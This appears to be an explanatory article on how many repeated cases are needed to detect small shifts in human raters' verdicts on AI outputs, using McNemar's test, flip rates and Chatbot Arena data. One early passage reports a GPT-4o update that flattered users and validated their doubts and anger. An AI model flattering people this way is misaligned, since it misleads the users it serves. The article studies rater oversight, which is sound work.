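# Statistical power for detecting small directional shifts in overseer verdicts

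## What a repeated audit of human verdicts can measure

A repeated audit of human verdicts tests whether the people who judge the outputs of AI systems have become more lenient or more severe. The same people judge the same outputs two or more times, weeks or months apart, and an analyst compares their verdicts. Because the outputs have not changed, a shift too large to be due to chance must come from the people or their working conditions.

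An overseer, or rater, is a person whose judgments of AI outputs help train, evaluate or approve an AI system. A verdict is one rater's judgment of one output, in the simplest case "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

### What depends on the verdicts

Developers train language models partly on what people think of their answers. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes modern models as critically dependent on such judgments, and lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the reasons the judgments may contain systematic error. Google and OpenAI use human raters to test and improve AI answers, as Schwartz reported in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026). Verdicts also matter after training. Buyers pick models from leaderboards built on human votes, and providers watch user ratings for signs that a release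 has got worse, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu note in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of the public comparison site Chatbot Arena.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that used human verdicts both to train the model and to approve it. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signals. Before launch, in-house experts tried the new model and a small group of users received it as a test. Some experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the users liked it and OpenAI launched it. The model turned out to flatter people and validate their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company explained that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This could have happened without anyone's standards changing over time, but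 the episode shows that a bias in one direction, shared by many verdicts, can shape a released model.

Random error is less dangerous than a shift shared by all raters, because averaging reduces it. If chance typically puts one rater's acceptance rate 3 percentage points too high or too low, averaging 12 such raters with independent errors reduces the typical error to 0.9 points, and averaging 1,200 reduces it to below 0.1. But if every rater has become 3 points more lenient, the average is 3 points too high whether there are 12 raters or 1,200. Expected squared error is bias squared plus variance, and collecting more verdicts reduces only the variance. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic apply the same split to the mistakes of AI models.

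Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate how such a bias could carry through training. In one example, strain shifts some raters' judgment by 15 percentage points in favour of one kind of answer, and these raters supply a fifth of the comparisons. The overall preference for those answers then rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. A reward model, which learns from the comparisons to score answers, would raise its relative score for the favoured answer by about 0.12. Training against those scores multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. With λ at 0.1, the odds would more than triple. These values are assumed, and nobody has measured the effect in a real system, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)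 also warns that subtle biases in preference data easily pass into the final model.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), however, provides some evidence that systematic shifts in labels have little effect. Reward models trained on graded preference labels with such shifts had average accuracies between 0.808 and 0.846 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. Random corruption did more damage, and fully random labels reduced accuracy to roughly chance. The systematic shifts probably mattered little because RewardBench tests which answer the model ranks higher, and a shift that affects all labels alike can leave the ranking intact. But a shift in the threshold for an acceptable-or-unacceptable verdict can change the verdict itself, and a shift that favours one kind of answer can also change a ranking.

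### The steps of an audit

Suppose an organisation with 12 raters wants to know whether their standards are moving. It first picks 400 AI outputs and stores each with its prompt, never altering them. These fixed cases fall into 20 predefined types of 20 cases each, such as medical advice or requests for flattery. Keeping an AI model unchanged would not be enough because, as Chen and colleagues note, the model would still receive new prompts. They suggest fixed pairs of prompt and answer as a stricter anchor, and panels in which the same people rate fixed answers at intervals.

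The raters then judge the cases for the first time, and these verdicts form the baseline. (An organisation can also pool several early rounds into a baseline.) Every month afterwards, the same raters judge the same cases again without seeing their earlier verdicts. After each of these audit rounds, the analyst compares the new verdicts with the baseline, case by case and rater by rater.

It matters that the raters stay the same. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied human ratings of an AI system that conducts job interviews. Two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and when the stricter one joined, the raw scores flattened. After adjustment for the reviewers, the system had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. Their model treats a score as the sum of the system's quality, the rater's severity and chance, with severity constant and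 quality free to move. An audit turns this round and holds quality constant. For a graded score y that rater r gives to case i in round t, one can write

y(i,r,t) = q(i) + l(r,t) + u(t) + e(i,r,t)

where q is the quality of the case, l the rater's leniency, u any influence on everybody in that round, and e chance. Subtract the same rater's baseline score for the same case and q disappears:

y(i,r,t) − y(i,r,0) = [l(r,t) − l(r,0)] + [u(t) − u(0)] + [e(i,r,t) − e(i,r,0)]

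The audit is meant to measure the change in leniency. The middle bracket is the round effect, a temporary influence on all verdicts in one round, such as a news story about a chatbot's bad medical advice or a new screen layout. Two rounds cannot separate it from a lasting change in the raters, but more rounds help. If acceptance rises by 1 point a month for five months, that is drift, a directional shift that builds up gradually. If it jumps by 5 points in one month and falls back the next, a round effect is more likely.

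School testing programs have run such audits for years under the name trend scoring. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes this as rescoring old responses later to see whether scoring has become more lenient or more strict. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) gives its current scorers a pool of responses from a prior assessment. In AI research the practice is newer and often smaller in scale. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), scientists rated one repeated research idea among changing ones. Their ratings of the identical text agreed only moderately, and the study concludes that one-time human ratings are unstable. A single repeated item can reveal a shift but not whether it extends to other kinds of material, so this audit uses 400 cases in 20 types.

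### Counting flips

A flip is a case on which the same rater gives different verdicts in two rounds. People flip without any change of standard, because they are tired or because the case is close to the line. In the running example, chance alone flips 20% of repeated verdicts. Take one rater who judges all 400 cases twice and accepts 240 of them, or 60%, at baseline. About 80 verdicts will flip. If they split evenly, the result looks like this:

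| | Later: acceptable | Later: unacceptable | Baseline total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: acceptable | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Baseline: unacceptable | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Later total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

The rater has reversed 80 verdicts and the acceptance rate is still 60%. Now let 50 verdicts flip towards acceptable and 30 towards unacceptable:

| | Later: acceptable | Later: unacceptable | Baseline total |
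|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: acceptable | 210 | 30 | 240 |
| Baseline: unacceptable | 50 | 110 | 160 |
| Later total | 260 | 140 | 400 |

Acceptance has risen by 5 points to 65%, since (50 − 30)/400 = 0.05. The rater agrees with the baseline on 320 cases in both tables, so a report of "80% agreement" would miss the difference. Agreement measures how consistent the verdicts are, and only the balance of the flips shows the direction of a shift. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) likewise explains that, in paired comparisons of AI systems, unchanged pairs carry no information about which system is ahead.

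The 50 to 30 split is moderately strong evidence of a directional shift, meaning a change in the share of acceptable verdicts on the same cases beyond what chance flips produce. Chance flips behave like 80 tosses of a fair coin, which would produce a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, about 3 times in 100. Their net effect on the acceptance rate has a typical size of √80/400, or 2.2 percentage points. This is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.

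Small audits yield few changed verdicts, which limits their power to detect a directional shift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two annotators unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One kept the original label on 61 items and the other on 67. The first annotator added the label "annoying" to three items and removed it from four, as even a split as seven changes allow. The second added it to two and removed it from none, which is not statistically significant because two changes would go the same way half the time by chance. Even if every change goes the same way, it takes at least six to reach significance at the usual 5% level. The second annotator's use of "annoying" on one group of items had risen from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches, but there were too few repeats to determine whether the annotator's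 standard had moved.

The 50-to-30 comparison is a pooled test, which averages over all case types, so it dilutes a shift confined to one type. A rater who becomes 20 points more lenient only on requests for flattery moves the pooled rate by just 1 point.

### False alarms, misses and power

A test of this sort can raise a false alarm, reporting a shift when there is none, or it can miss a real shift. Banerjee, Chitnis and colleagues (2009), in *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors*, compare these to the errors of a criminal court, which presumes innocence and may convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. An audit presumes that standards have not moved. The false-alarm rate is the probability of reporting a shift when there is none. Power is the probability of reporting a shift of a stated size when it is real. The running example uses a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power,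 as many studies do, though Banerjee and colleagues call these values somewhat arbitrary.

Power is defined only for a shift of a given size. For the single rater above, a real shift of 5 points would set off the alarm in about 61% of audits, and one of 3 points in about 27%. A shift of 1 point would do so in about 7%, barely more often than no shift at all. The minimum detectable shift is the smallest shift that an audit would detect with a stated power, usually 80%, and for this rater it is about 6.3 points. It depends on noise as well as on the number of cases. A rater who flipped on 5% of cases instead of 20% would have a minimum detectable shift of 3.1 points on the same 400 cases. An audit detects smaller shifts less often, so one that raises no alarm does not show that the rater's standards stayed the same.

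The analyst should write down the suspected direction before seeing the data. A one-sided test has more power than a two-sided test to detect a shift in that direction because it doesn't also test for a shift in the other. *Determining the power of a 1-sided z-test* (Liang, Preacher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the same data yield p = .0377 one-sided, which is significant at 5%, and .0754 two-sided, which is not. In the audit, 48 flips in one direction and 32 in the other would give nearly the same p-values. An analyst who looks at the flips first, and then runs a one-sided test in whichever direction they lean, doubles the false-alarm rate from the reported 5% to 10%.

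For overseers, a two-sided test is usually the safer choice. Lenient raters let bad outputs through and severe ones reject good outputs, and an organisation that tested only for leniency would have missed the growing harshness that Chen and colleagues found. Recording the predicted direction is still useful with a two-sided test. If nothing has changed, the test has only a 2.5% chance of showing a shift in that direction, and nobody can later claim that the organisation expected a pattern it found by searching.

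An audit repeated monthly can also use control charts and e-processes. A control chart plots the acceptance rate for each round and triggers an alarm when the rate crosses a set limit. Its average run length is the mean number of rounds before an alarm. If standards never shifted and each month carried an independent 5% risk of a false alarm, the average run length would be 20 months. An e-process is a running measure of evidence of a shift, which the analyst can check at any time without raising the false-alarm rate. It starts at 1, and if standards never shift, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

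### Movement and quality

Suppose the audit finds that the 12 raters' acceptance rate for the medical answers has fallen 5 percentage points since baseline. The raters may have grown weary and begun rejecting anything long, or they may have learned to spot a dangerous drug interaction they used to overlook, in which case the baseline verdicts were worse. The flips would look the same in both cases. Similarly, Chen and colleagues cannot tell from votes alone whether their voters have raised their threshold or are scrutinising the same answers more closely. They add that not all drift should be removed, since people's needs may really have risen. A detected shift therefore shows that verdicts moved, in which direction and by roughly how much. To judge whether they became worse, the organisation needs a standard from outside the verdicts, such as cases whose flaws it already knows.

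## How large real shifts and real noise have been

To calculate power, a planner needs the size of the shift the audit should detect and the rate at which verdicts flip by chance. Published measurements give a plausible range for each, although few come from paid raters who judged identical AI outputs over many months.

### Chatbot Arena: fixed models, harsher votes

Some of the best evidence on people's verdicts on AI models comes from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad" before seeing the models' names. Chen and colleagues selected the 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions, meaning dated releases that the vendor presents as unchanging or models with published weights. They then compared votes on each pair of models only with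 votes on the same pair at other dates.

Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, on a mean of 17.1%. The standard error, which allows for weeks in which all votes moved together, was 0.18 points. In 2024, when people cast 92% of these votes, the share rose by 1.91 points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that drew at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But most pairs stayed on the site for only a few months, so the long trend comes from many short, overlapping records. In the few pairs with at least six months of votes, the share rose more slowly, by 1.10 points a month.

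A "both are bad" vote rejects two answers, but the verdict in the running example concerns only one. If the two answers failed independently and equally often, each would fail about 41% of the time, and its failure rate would rise by 2.1 points a month. If they always failed together, the rise would be 1.71 points a month. About 2 points a month is a reasonable estimate for a single answer.

Individual voters became harsher over time. Their share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month among 24,508 voter identifiers active for at least a month, and by 2.30 (standard error 0.68) among voters who met the same pair again more than a month later. Newcomers also started with a higher standard. For each month later that people first voted, their first vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad", so hiring new raters could not have restored the old standard.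 Meeting a strong model did not make a voter's next verdict harsher, which fits a standard that changes slowly with experience.

Harder prompts could produce the same pattern, so Chen and colleagues controlled for language, code, mathematics and seven difficulty tags. The rise was still 1.63 points a month, and it was 1.30 on easy, single-exchange English prompts. The pattern could also arise if vendors changed how they serve a fixed model, for instance with a new system prompt. The rise was 1.16 points among models whose answers kept a stable length and 2.12 among pairs of models with published weights. The site's developers changed the voting page 56 times, and comparing only votes cast between consecutive changes gives 1.03. Across 28 variants of the analysis, the estimate ranged from 0.97 to 2.61. A planner should use that range rather than the headline figure alone.

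The share also jumped suddenly, by 8.7 points around 7 August 2024, when traffic to the site surged, and by 5 points when GPT-4o arrived that May. In an audit, a round effect of this size could be mistaken for several months of drift, or could hide it.

Arena's prompts changed over time, even though its models stayed fixed. The log contains no text, so part of the rise could come from changes in what people asked that were too subtle for the difficulty tags to capture. The voter identifiers come from network addresses and may not always correspond to one person. The voters were volunteers with an interest in comparing AI. The data end in August 2024, so they cannot show whether standards kept rising as models improved further.

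### Absolute and comparative verdicts

From January to August 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end as at the start. The 95% interval for the change over the whole period runs from −1.9 to 1.9 points. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same period. In the first months of the 2023 record, the stronger model's share fell, at its lowest to 9.4 points below the May level, but that drop is based on few votes and a small set of early models.

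An organisation should therefore audit the kind of verdict it uses. If its raters normally approve or reject single answers, but choose the better of two stored answers in the audit, their choices could stay steady while their threshold for approval moved by 10 points. If they normally only choose between answers, an audit of acceptability could flag a change that doesn't affect their choices. Chen and colleagues suggest recording a forced choice and a separate acceptability judgment on every comparison, which covers both cases.

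The flat trend does not prove that comparisons are immune. It is an average, and opposite changes on different pairs would cancel in it.

### Rater severity in examinations

Arena gave its voters no scoring guide. Examination raters usually have one, along with training, so they are a closer match for professional overseers. Examination raters' scoring has often drifted only slightly, and the direction of the drift varies.

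Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises the company's research on rater severity in a multi-state US testing programme over three annual administrations, from 2016 to 2018. The raters scored benchmark responses that experts had already scored, which allowed a direct comparison. Severity in mathematics was relatively stable. Raters became slightly more severe on short English answers, while on essays they became slightly more severe for some traits and moderately more lenient for others. The cumulative effect on a student's result was less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points wide. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel in that total, so there could still be a sizeable shift on a single trait.

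*A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* (Zupanc and Štrumbelj, 2018) analysed 38,910 Slovenian school-leaving essays scored by 221 teachers between 2010 and 2014. It found no discernible drift in severity as raters gained years of service. Lasting differences between raters accounted for 60% of the variation in estimated bias, and differences between years for less than 1%. But the essay topic changed every year, and the model assumes that the biases of all raters sum to zero. If every teacher had become two points more lenient in 2013, the change would have appeared in the model's estimates as better essays.

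The same gap affects Zhang and Esposito's evidence on the two people who reviewed an AI interviewer. The difference in severity between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations over nine batches, with no trend. The reviewers did not drift steadily apart, but as Zhang and Esposito acknowledge, they could have drifted together. Results like these provide some reassurance about individual raters but little evidence about whether all raters have shifted together.

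Examiners' severity has shifted more noticeably over days and weeks. Zupanc and Štrumbelj cite a study by Congdon and McQueen in which severity differed between scoring days by 0.14 score points, or 24% of a standard deviation. Other short-term studies in their review found no drift, or found that raters moved closer to the average rater. One found that raters became more severe by a statistically significant amount, but too little to matter in practice.

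Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, reviews further cases from professional and clinical examinations. In one, essay and oral examiners showed unstable severity in two of three grading periods. In another, researchers corrected clinical examination scores using earlier estimates of each rater's severity. The corrections worked for one to two months, but after five or six months they were ineffective and could make the scores worse. In several studies, training and feedback reduced differences between raters but did not remove them. Park's own simulations found that changes in severity had minimal effect on how a statistical model classified the essays, probably because the model estimates and adjusts for each rater's severity. Raw verdicts do not include this adjustment.

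For trained raters of AI outputs, 1 to 2 points a month is a reasonable estimate for a fast shift, and slower movement seems more likely. The estimate is a judgment because exam scores do not convert neatly into acceptance rates. The direction is also uncertain. Arena's voters became harsher, while the scientists in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* raised their rating of one unchanged idea by 0.44 points between two waves.

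### How often people change a repeated verdict

Direct measurements of noise are scarcer and smaller. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* provides one, from two annotators who labelled uses of a phrase as annoying, legitimate or unsure. Each later relabelled 40 items from each of two batches, shown under new identifiers. Together they changed 32 of the 160 labels, or 20%. On a separate set of items, each annotator also repeated 80% of their labels.

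Choices between answers were less stable in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users. Ten people compared pairs of answers to their own questions and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later, without seeing their first choices. A move to "about the same" counts as a change here.

| Repeated judgment | Repeats | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Label for a phrase, first annotator | 80 | 24% |
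| Label for a phrase, second annotator | 80 | 16% |
| Choice between two answers, strong preference at first | 46 | 26% |
| Choice between two answers, slight preference at first | 29 | 41% |

Over all 75 comparisons, 32% changed. The slight preferences changed most, as one would expect of cases close to the line.

The annotators' 20% includes switches to and from "unsure", an option that the running example does not have. Only nine of the 160 repeats, or 6%, moved into or out of "annoying". That rate is low partly because the annotators used the label on only about 8% of items, which limits how often it can flip. If two rounds of verdicts were unrelated and each accepted a share p of the cases, they would disagree on 2p(1 − p) of them, which is 15% when p is 8% and 48% when p is 60%. The annotators' labels flipped almost two-fifths as often as unrelated labels would. The same fraction at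 60% acceptance gives a flip rate of about 18%. Because this estimate rests on only nine flips, the true figure could be under 10% or over 30%.

Other datasets contain similar prompts instead of exact repeats. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), examines how consistently people rated such prompts. The typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the similar pairs in the PRISM dataset and on roughly a third in PluriHarms. These rates probably overstate pure noise, since a small difference between prompts can justify a different score. On exact repeats, AI judges are somewhat more consistent than people. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a model judging with random sampling repeated its own verdict 86% of the time.

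The figures support planning for a flip rate of 20% for acceptable-or-unacceptable verdicts and closer to 30% for choices between two answers. The standard error grows with the square root of the flip rate, so for one rater with 400 cases, the minimum detectable shift is 6.3 points at 20% flips and 7.7 points at 30%.

### Measuring the flip rate before the audit

An organisation can replace the borrowed value with its own by running a short repeat. In the running example, it could draw 50 of the 400 cases at random and have all 12 raters judge them twice, a few days apart. The second sitting adds 600 verdicts, an eighth of the 4,800 in a full audit round. The repeated cases should reappear in a new order, under new identifiers and mixed with other material, and the raters should choose from the same verdict options as in the audit.

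A few days to two weeks is a sensible interval between the first rating and the repeat, provided that the instructions and the screen stay the same. Raters may remember their answers if the repeat comes after an hour, which would make the flip rate look too low. After three months, their standards may have shifted, and some of the flips would be real change.

With 600 repeats and a true flip rate of 20%, the estimate would usually fall between 17% and 23%. The real uncertainty is larger, because some raters flip more than others and several raters tend to flip on the same borderline cases. Planning on the upper end of the interval is prudent. Individual rates are far less certain. With 80 repeats, a rater whose true rate is 20% could easily show 12% or 28%, so the two annotators' 24% and 16% may reflect no real difference.

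The organisation should also check the direction of the flips. By chance alone, about 120 flips should split roughly evenly, with a typical difference of 11 between the two directions. A split of 80 to 40 within a few days would mean that something had shifted the verdicts as a whole, perhaps what the raters learned in the first sitting. The organisation should find the cause before it collects a baseline, for example by giving the raters a practice session first.

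### Choosing the smallest shift that matters

Planners should choose the other input, the target shift, by considering what harm a shift of that size would do. They should not use the minimum detectable shift for the cases and raters the budget allows. For the single rater above, that would make the target 6.3 points, a number that depends on noise and budget, not on harm.

Zhang and Esposito model a firm that monitors an AI agent. The firm's loss equals the cost of one failure times the number of sessions times the failure rate. They also prove that evaluation has no value if the firm cannot adjust its repairs to the findings. Both ideas apply to raters. The planner estimates the loss from the errors that a shift would let through, then works out how large the shift must be to justify a response.

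Suppose the raters approve or reject 50,000 answers a month. Each percentage point of added leniency lets through 500 answers that the baseline standard would have stopped. If one in ten of these leads to a problem that costs $100 to fix, a point of leniency costs $5,000 a month. Suppose also that retraining the raters costs $30,000 and restores the baseline standard for two months. Retraining pays for itself once the shift exceeds 3 points, so the audit should be able to detect a shift of that size.

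When verdicts feed into training, the tolerable shift can be much smaller. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's arithmetic, a 3-point bias more than tripled the odds of the favoured answer. The same arithmetic can be used to find the largest tolerable bias. For a developer who could accept a 50% rise in those odds, the limit would be about 1 point with the penalty strength λ at 0.1, and about 10 points with λ at 1. Two organisations with identical raters can therefore need very different audits if they train with different values of λ.

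The harm from a shift also depends on its direction and the type of case. Two points of leniency on medical advice may do more damage than ten points of severity on writing style. An organisation can set a separate target for each direction and type of case, provided it does so before seeing the verdicts. Each target also needs a time limit. A 3-point shift builds up in six weeks at 2 points a month, but takes six months at half a point a month, which leaves more rounds to catch it.

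With enough verdicts, even a harmless shift of half a point becomes statistically significant. An organisation that sets a target in advance can tell when it doesn't need to act on such a result.

Sometimes the target shift is too small to detect within the budget. The organisation can then pay for more verdicts, or accept lower power and record that it has done so. Raising the target to fit the budget would not reduce the harm that a smaller shift causes.

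## How many fixed cases a comparison of two rounds needs

A short formula gives the number of fixed cases needed for a target shift and flip rate. In the simplest audit, the same rater judges each case once at baseline and once later, so each case yields one pair of verdicts. The formula treats these pairs as independent, which is only an approximation because one rater's verdicts can move together. The 4,800 pairs from all 12 raters in the running example do not count as 4,800 independent pairs.

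### McNemar's test

The standard test for such pairs is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the flips. If b verdicts flip towards acceptable and c towards unacceptable, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

When nothing has shifted, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. For the rater with 50 flips one way and 30 the other, it is 20²/80 = 5.0, which is significant (p = 0.025). For an even split of 40 and 40, it is zero.

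An analyst who overlooks the pairing can miss this shift. Comparing 240 acceptances out of 400 with 260 out of 400, as if they came from different cases, gives p = 0.14. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake in testing whether cheaper ways of running a language model reduce its accuracy. For a model that answers half the questions correctly and switches between right and wrong on 10% of them, ignoring the pairing makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is. For the rater above, the factor is about 1.5.

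Their experiments also show that a high flip rate is a poor sign of lost accuracy. Two lower-precision versions of one Llama model each changed about 9% of the results on some 25,000 questions. One lost 0.79 percentage points of accuracy, far more than chance would explain, and the other lost none.

### From flips to a number of cases

The formula comes from scoring each case +1 if the verdict flips towards acceptable, −1 if it flips towards unacceptable and 0 if it stays the same. The average score is the measured shift. If d is the true shift and f is the share of cases that flip in either direction, the variance of the score is f − d², because the squared score is 1 for every flip and 0 otherwise, so its mean is f. If there is no shift, the variance is f.

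The test raises an alarm when the measured shift is more than z(a) standard errors from zero, where the standard error is √(f/n) and z(a) is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test. If the true shift is d, the measured shift varies around d with a standard error of √((f − d²)/n). It will cross the alarm line 80% of the time if d lies z(b) = 0.84 of these standard errors beyond the line:

d = z(a)√(f/n) + z(b)√((f − d²)/n)

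Solving for n gives the number of cases:

n = [z(a)√f + z(b)√(f − d²)]² / d²

The online calculator *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare Paired Proportions* uses this formula and cites a 1987 paper by Connor as its source. For a 5-point shift when 20% of verdicts flip, the formula gives (0.877 + 0.374)²/0.05², or 626 cases after rounding up.

| Shift to detect | Cases at 10% flips | Cases at 20% flips | Cases at 30% flips |
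|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 77 | 155 | 234 |
| 5 points | 312 | 626 | 940 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,742 | 2,614 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,923 | 5,885 |
| 1 point | 7,847 | 15,696 | 23,545 |

Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, because the standard error must also be halved and it falls only with the square root of the number of cases. When the shift d is small, d² is negligible next to the flip rate f, and the formula shortens to n ≈ 7.85f/d². The number of cases needed therefore also grows in proportion to the flip rate.

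The short version of the formula can be rearranged to give the minimum detectable shift, 2.80√(f/n). With 400 cases and 20% flips, that is 2.80 × √(0.20/400), or 6.3 points, the figure for a single rater in the running example. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* puts the minimum detectable difference between AI systems at 8.3 to 10.4 points on sets of 200 questions, although papers in that field often report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions. In the paper's repeated random draws of 200 questions from 900, 36% reversed the direction of the difference found on all 900.

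The organisation that loses money once leniency exceeds 3 points would need 1,742 cases from one rater, over four times as many as it has. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) simulated a similar problem with language models in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. With a 2-point difference and 10% of items flipping, a test set of 500 items had about 25% power, and one of 2,000 had nearly 80%. The result for 2,000 items closely matches the table.

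Card and colleagues also found that when the smaller test produced a significant result, it overstated the true difference by a factor of 1.9 on average, because only unusually large estimates reached significance. With the same exaggeration here, if the rater's true shift were 3 points, the audits that raised an alarm would estimate it at 5.7 points on average. An organisation that relied on this estimate could spend too much on retraining.

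### How far to trust the formula

*Power and sample size evaluation for the mcnemar test* (Lachin, 1992) compared four versions of this formula with the exact power of the test. Connor's version was fairly accurate and usually slightly conservative, giving a few more cases than necessary. A simpler version by Miettinen tended to give too few. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, a guide to experiments in which people sort stimuli into two classes, presents Miettinen's version, which would give 616 cases instead of 626.

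The version of the test matters somewhat more. An exact version treats each flipped verdict as a fair coin toss and calculates the p-value directly, without the approximation behind the 3.84 threshold. A "mid-p" version subtracts half the probability of the observed split from each tail of the exact test. For the split of 50 to 30, the p-value is 0.025 with the approximation, 0.026 with mid-p and 0.033 with the exact test.

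Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared these tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The approximate test's false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios but never rose above 5.4%. The mid-p test never exceeded 5%. The exact test stayed below 3.7% but had less power. To detect a 25-point change with 80% power, it needed 49 pairs on average, compared with 43 for mid-p and 42 for the approximate test. In an audit designed for a 5-point shift, the exact test would add roughly 40 cases to the 626. Fagerland and colleagues recommend mid-p and advise against ever using the exact test, and mid-p is a sensible default for an audit too.

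Both choices affect the number of cases less than the flip rate, f, does. A pilot of 600 repeats usually gives an estimate of f between 17% and 23%, which implies 532 to 720 cases for a 5-point shift. f also includes any flips that the shift itself causes. Suppose chance flips 10% of verdicts in each direction, and growing leniency adds another 5% towards acceptable without preventing any flips the other way. Then f is 25% and the audit needs 783 cases. This is pessimistic, because leniency would normally prevent some flips towards unacceptable, but a planner with room in the budget may want to allow for it.

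A comparison of two rounds needs many cases in large part because people are inconsistent. Kübler and colleagues detected an accuracy loss of 0.3 percentage points in one large model, using about 20,000 questions. The modified model's result differed from the original's on only 4% of them. A person who changed their verdict on 20% of cases between rounds would need to judge almost five times as many to detect a shift of the same size.

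### Repeated or fresh cases

An organisation could also draw a fresh sample of cases for each round. Each round's rate then has its own sampling error, because one sample may happen to contain more poor answers than the other. If both rounds use the same cases, the differences between cases cancel, and the only remaining noise comes from verdicts that flip between rounds.

Suppose a rater rejects 20% of cases at baseline and 25% later. Detecting this rise takes about 1,094 cases per round if each round uses fresh cases, compared with 626 if both rounds use the same cases and 20% of verdicts flip between them. Over both rounds, the rater gives 2,188 verdicts with fresh cases and 1,252 with repeated ones. Repetition reduces the number of cases needed by more when the acceptance rate is closer to half. For a rise in acceptance from 60% to 65%, as in the running example, fresh sampling needs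 1,471 cases per round and repetition still needs 626.

The advantage of repeating the same cases shrinks as the rater becomes less consistent. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for the share of pairs that disagree. For rates of 20% and 25%, the lower limit is the difference between them, 5%. The upper limit is p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂, or 35%, which a rater reaches if the first verdict on a case has no bearing on the second. If 5% of verdicts flip, all in the same direction, 155 repeated cases would be enough. At 35% the formula gives 1,097, so repeating cases does not reduce the number needed.

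The advantage of repeating cases also shrinks when the organisation already has a large set of baseline verdicts. If thousands of earlier verdicts had established a baseline rejection rate of almost exactly 20%, about 528 fresh cases in the later round would suffice, fewer than the 626 needed when cases are repeated. But the fresh cases would have to come from the same stored pool as the earlier ones. Otherwise, a better AI system could be mistaken for a more lenient rater.

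Fresh cases have a clear benefit because raters have no earlier verdicts on them to remember. Remembering earlier verdicts lowers the flip rate and can hide a real change of standard. Repeating a fixed set also measures the shift only on the cases in that set, so how well the result applies to daily work depends on how the organisation selected them.

### What a one-sided test saves

A one-sided 5% test lowers z(a) from 1.96 to 1.645. When 20% of verdicts flip, the number of cases needed to detect a 5-point shift falls by about a fifth, from 626 to 493. With the 400 cases of the running example, the minimum detectable shift falls from 6.3 to 5.6 points.

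In return, the organisation loses the ability to detect a shift in the other direction. If it tests for leniency and the rater becomes 10 points more severe, the result will not be significant, however many cases the audit contains.

Liang and colleagues argue for one-sided tests when theory strongly predicts the direction, since a two-sided test then uses half its allowed false-alarm rate on a direction nobody expects. They cite reviews of more than 490 applied studies in which over 90% of the stated hypotheses were directional. In radiotherapy, for example, researchers expect a higher dose to increase the probability of toxicity, other things being equal (*Voxel-Based Dose–Toxicity Modeling for Predicting Post-Radiotherapy Toxicity*, 2025). There is no comparable basis for predicting which way overseers' standards will shift, and published studies have found shifts in both directions.

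Banerjee and colleagues give the further justification that sometimes only one direction matters. They mention a test of whether a drug has more side effects than a placebo, where the opposite result would not be worth testing for. An organisation whose raters screen for dangerous outputs might decide to act only on a shift towards leniency. That makes sense only if needless rejections do little harm.

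As a compromise, an organisation can divide the 5% significance level unevenly, for example 4% for leniency and 1% for severity. It would then need 536 cases for 80% power against a 5-point shift towards leniency, which is 90 fewer than the ordinary two-sided test requires. With those 536 cases, it would have about 60% power against an equal shift towards severity.

### Graded scores

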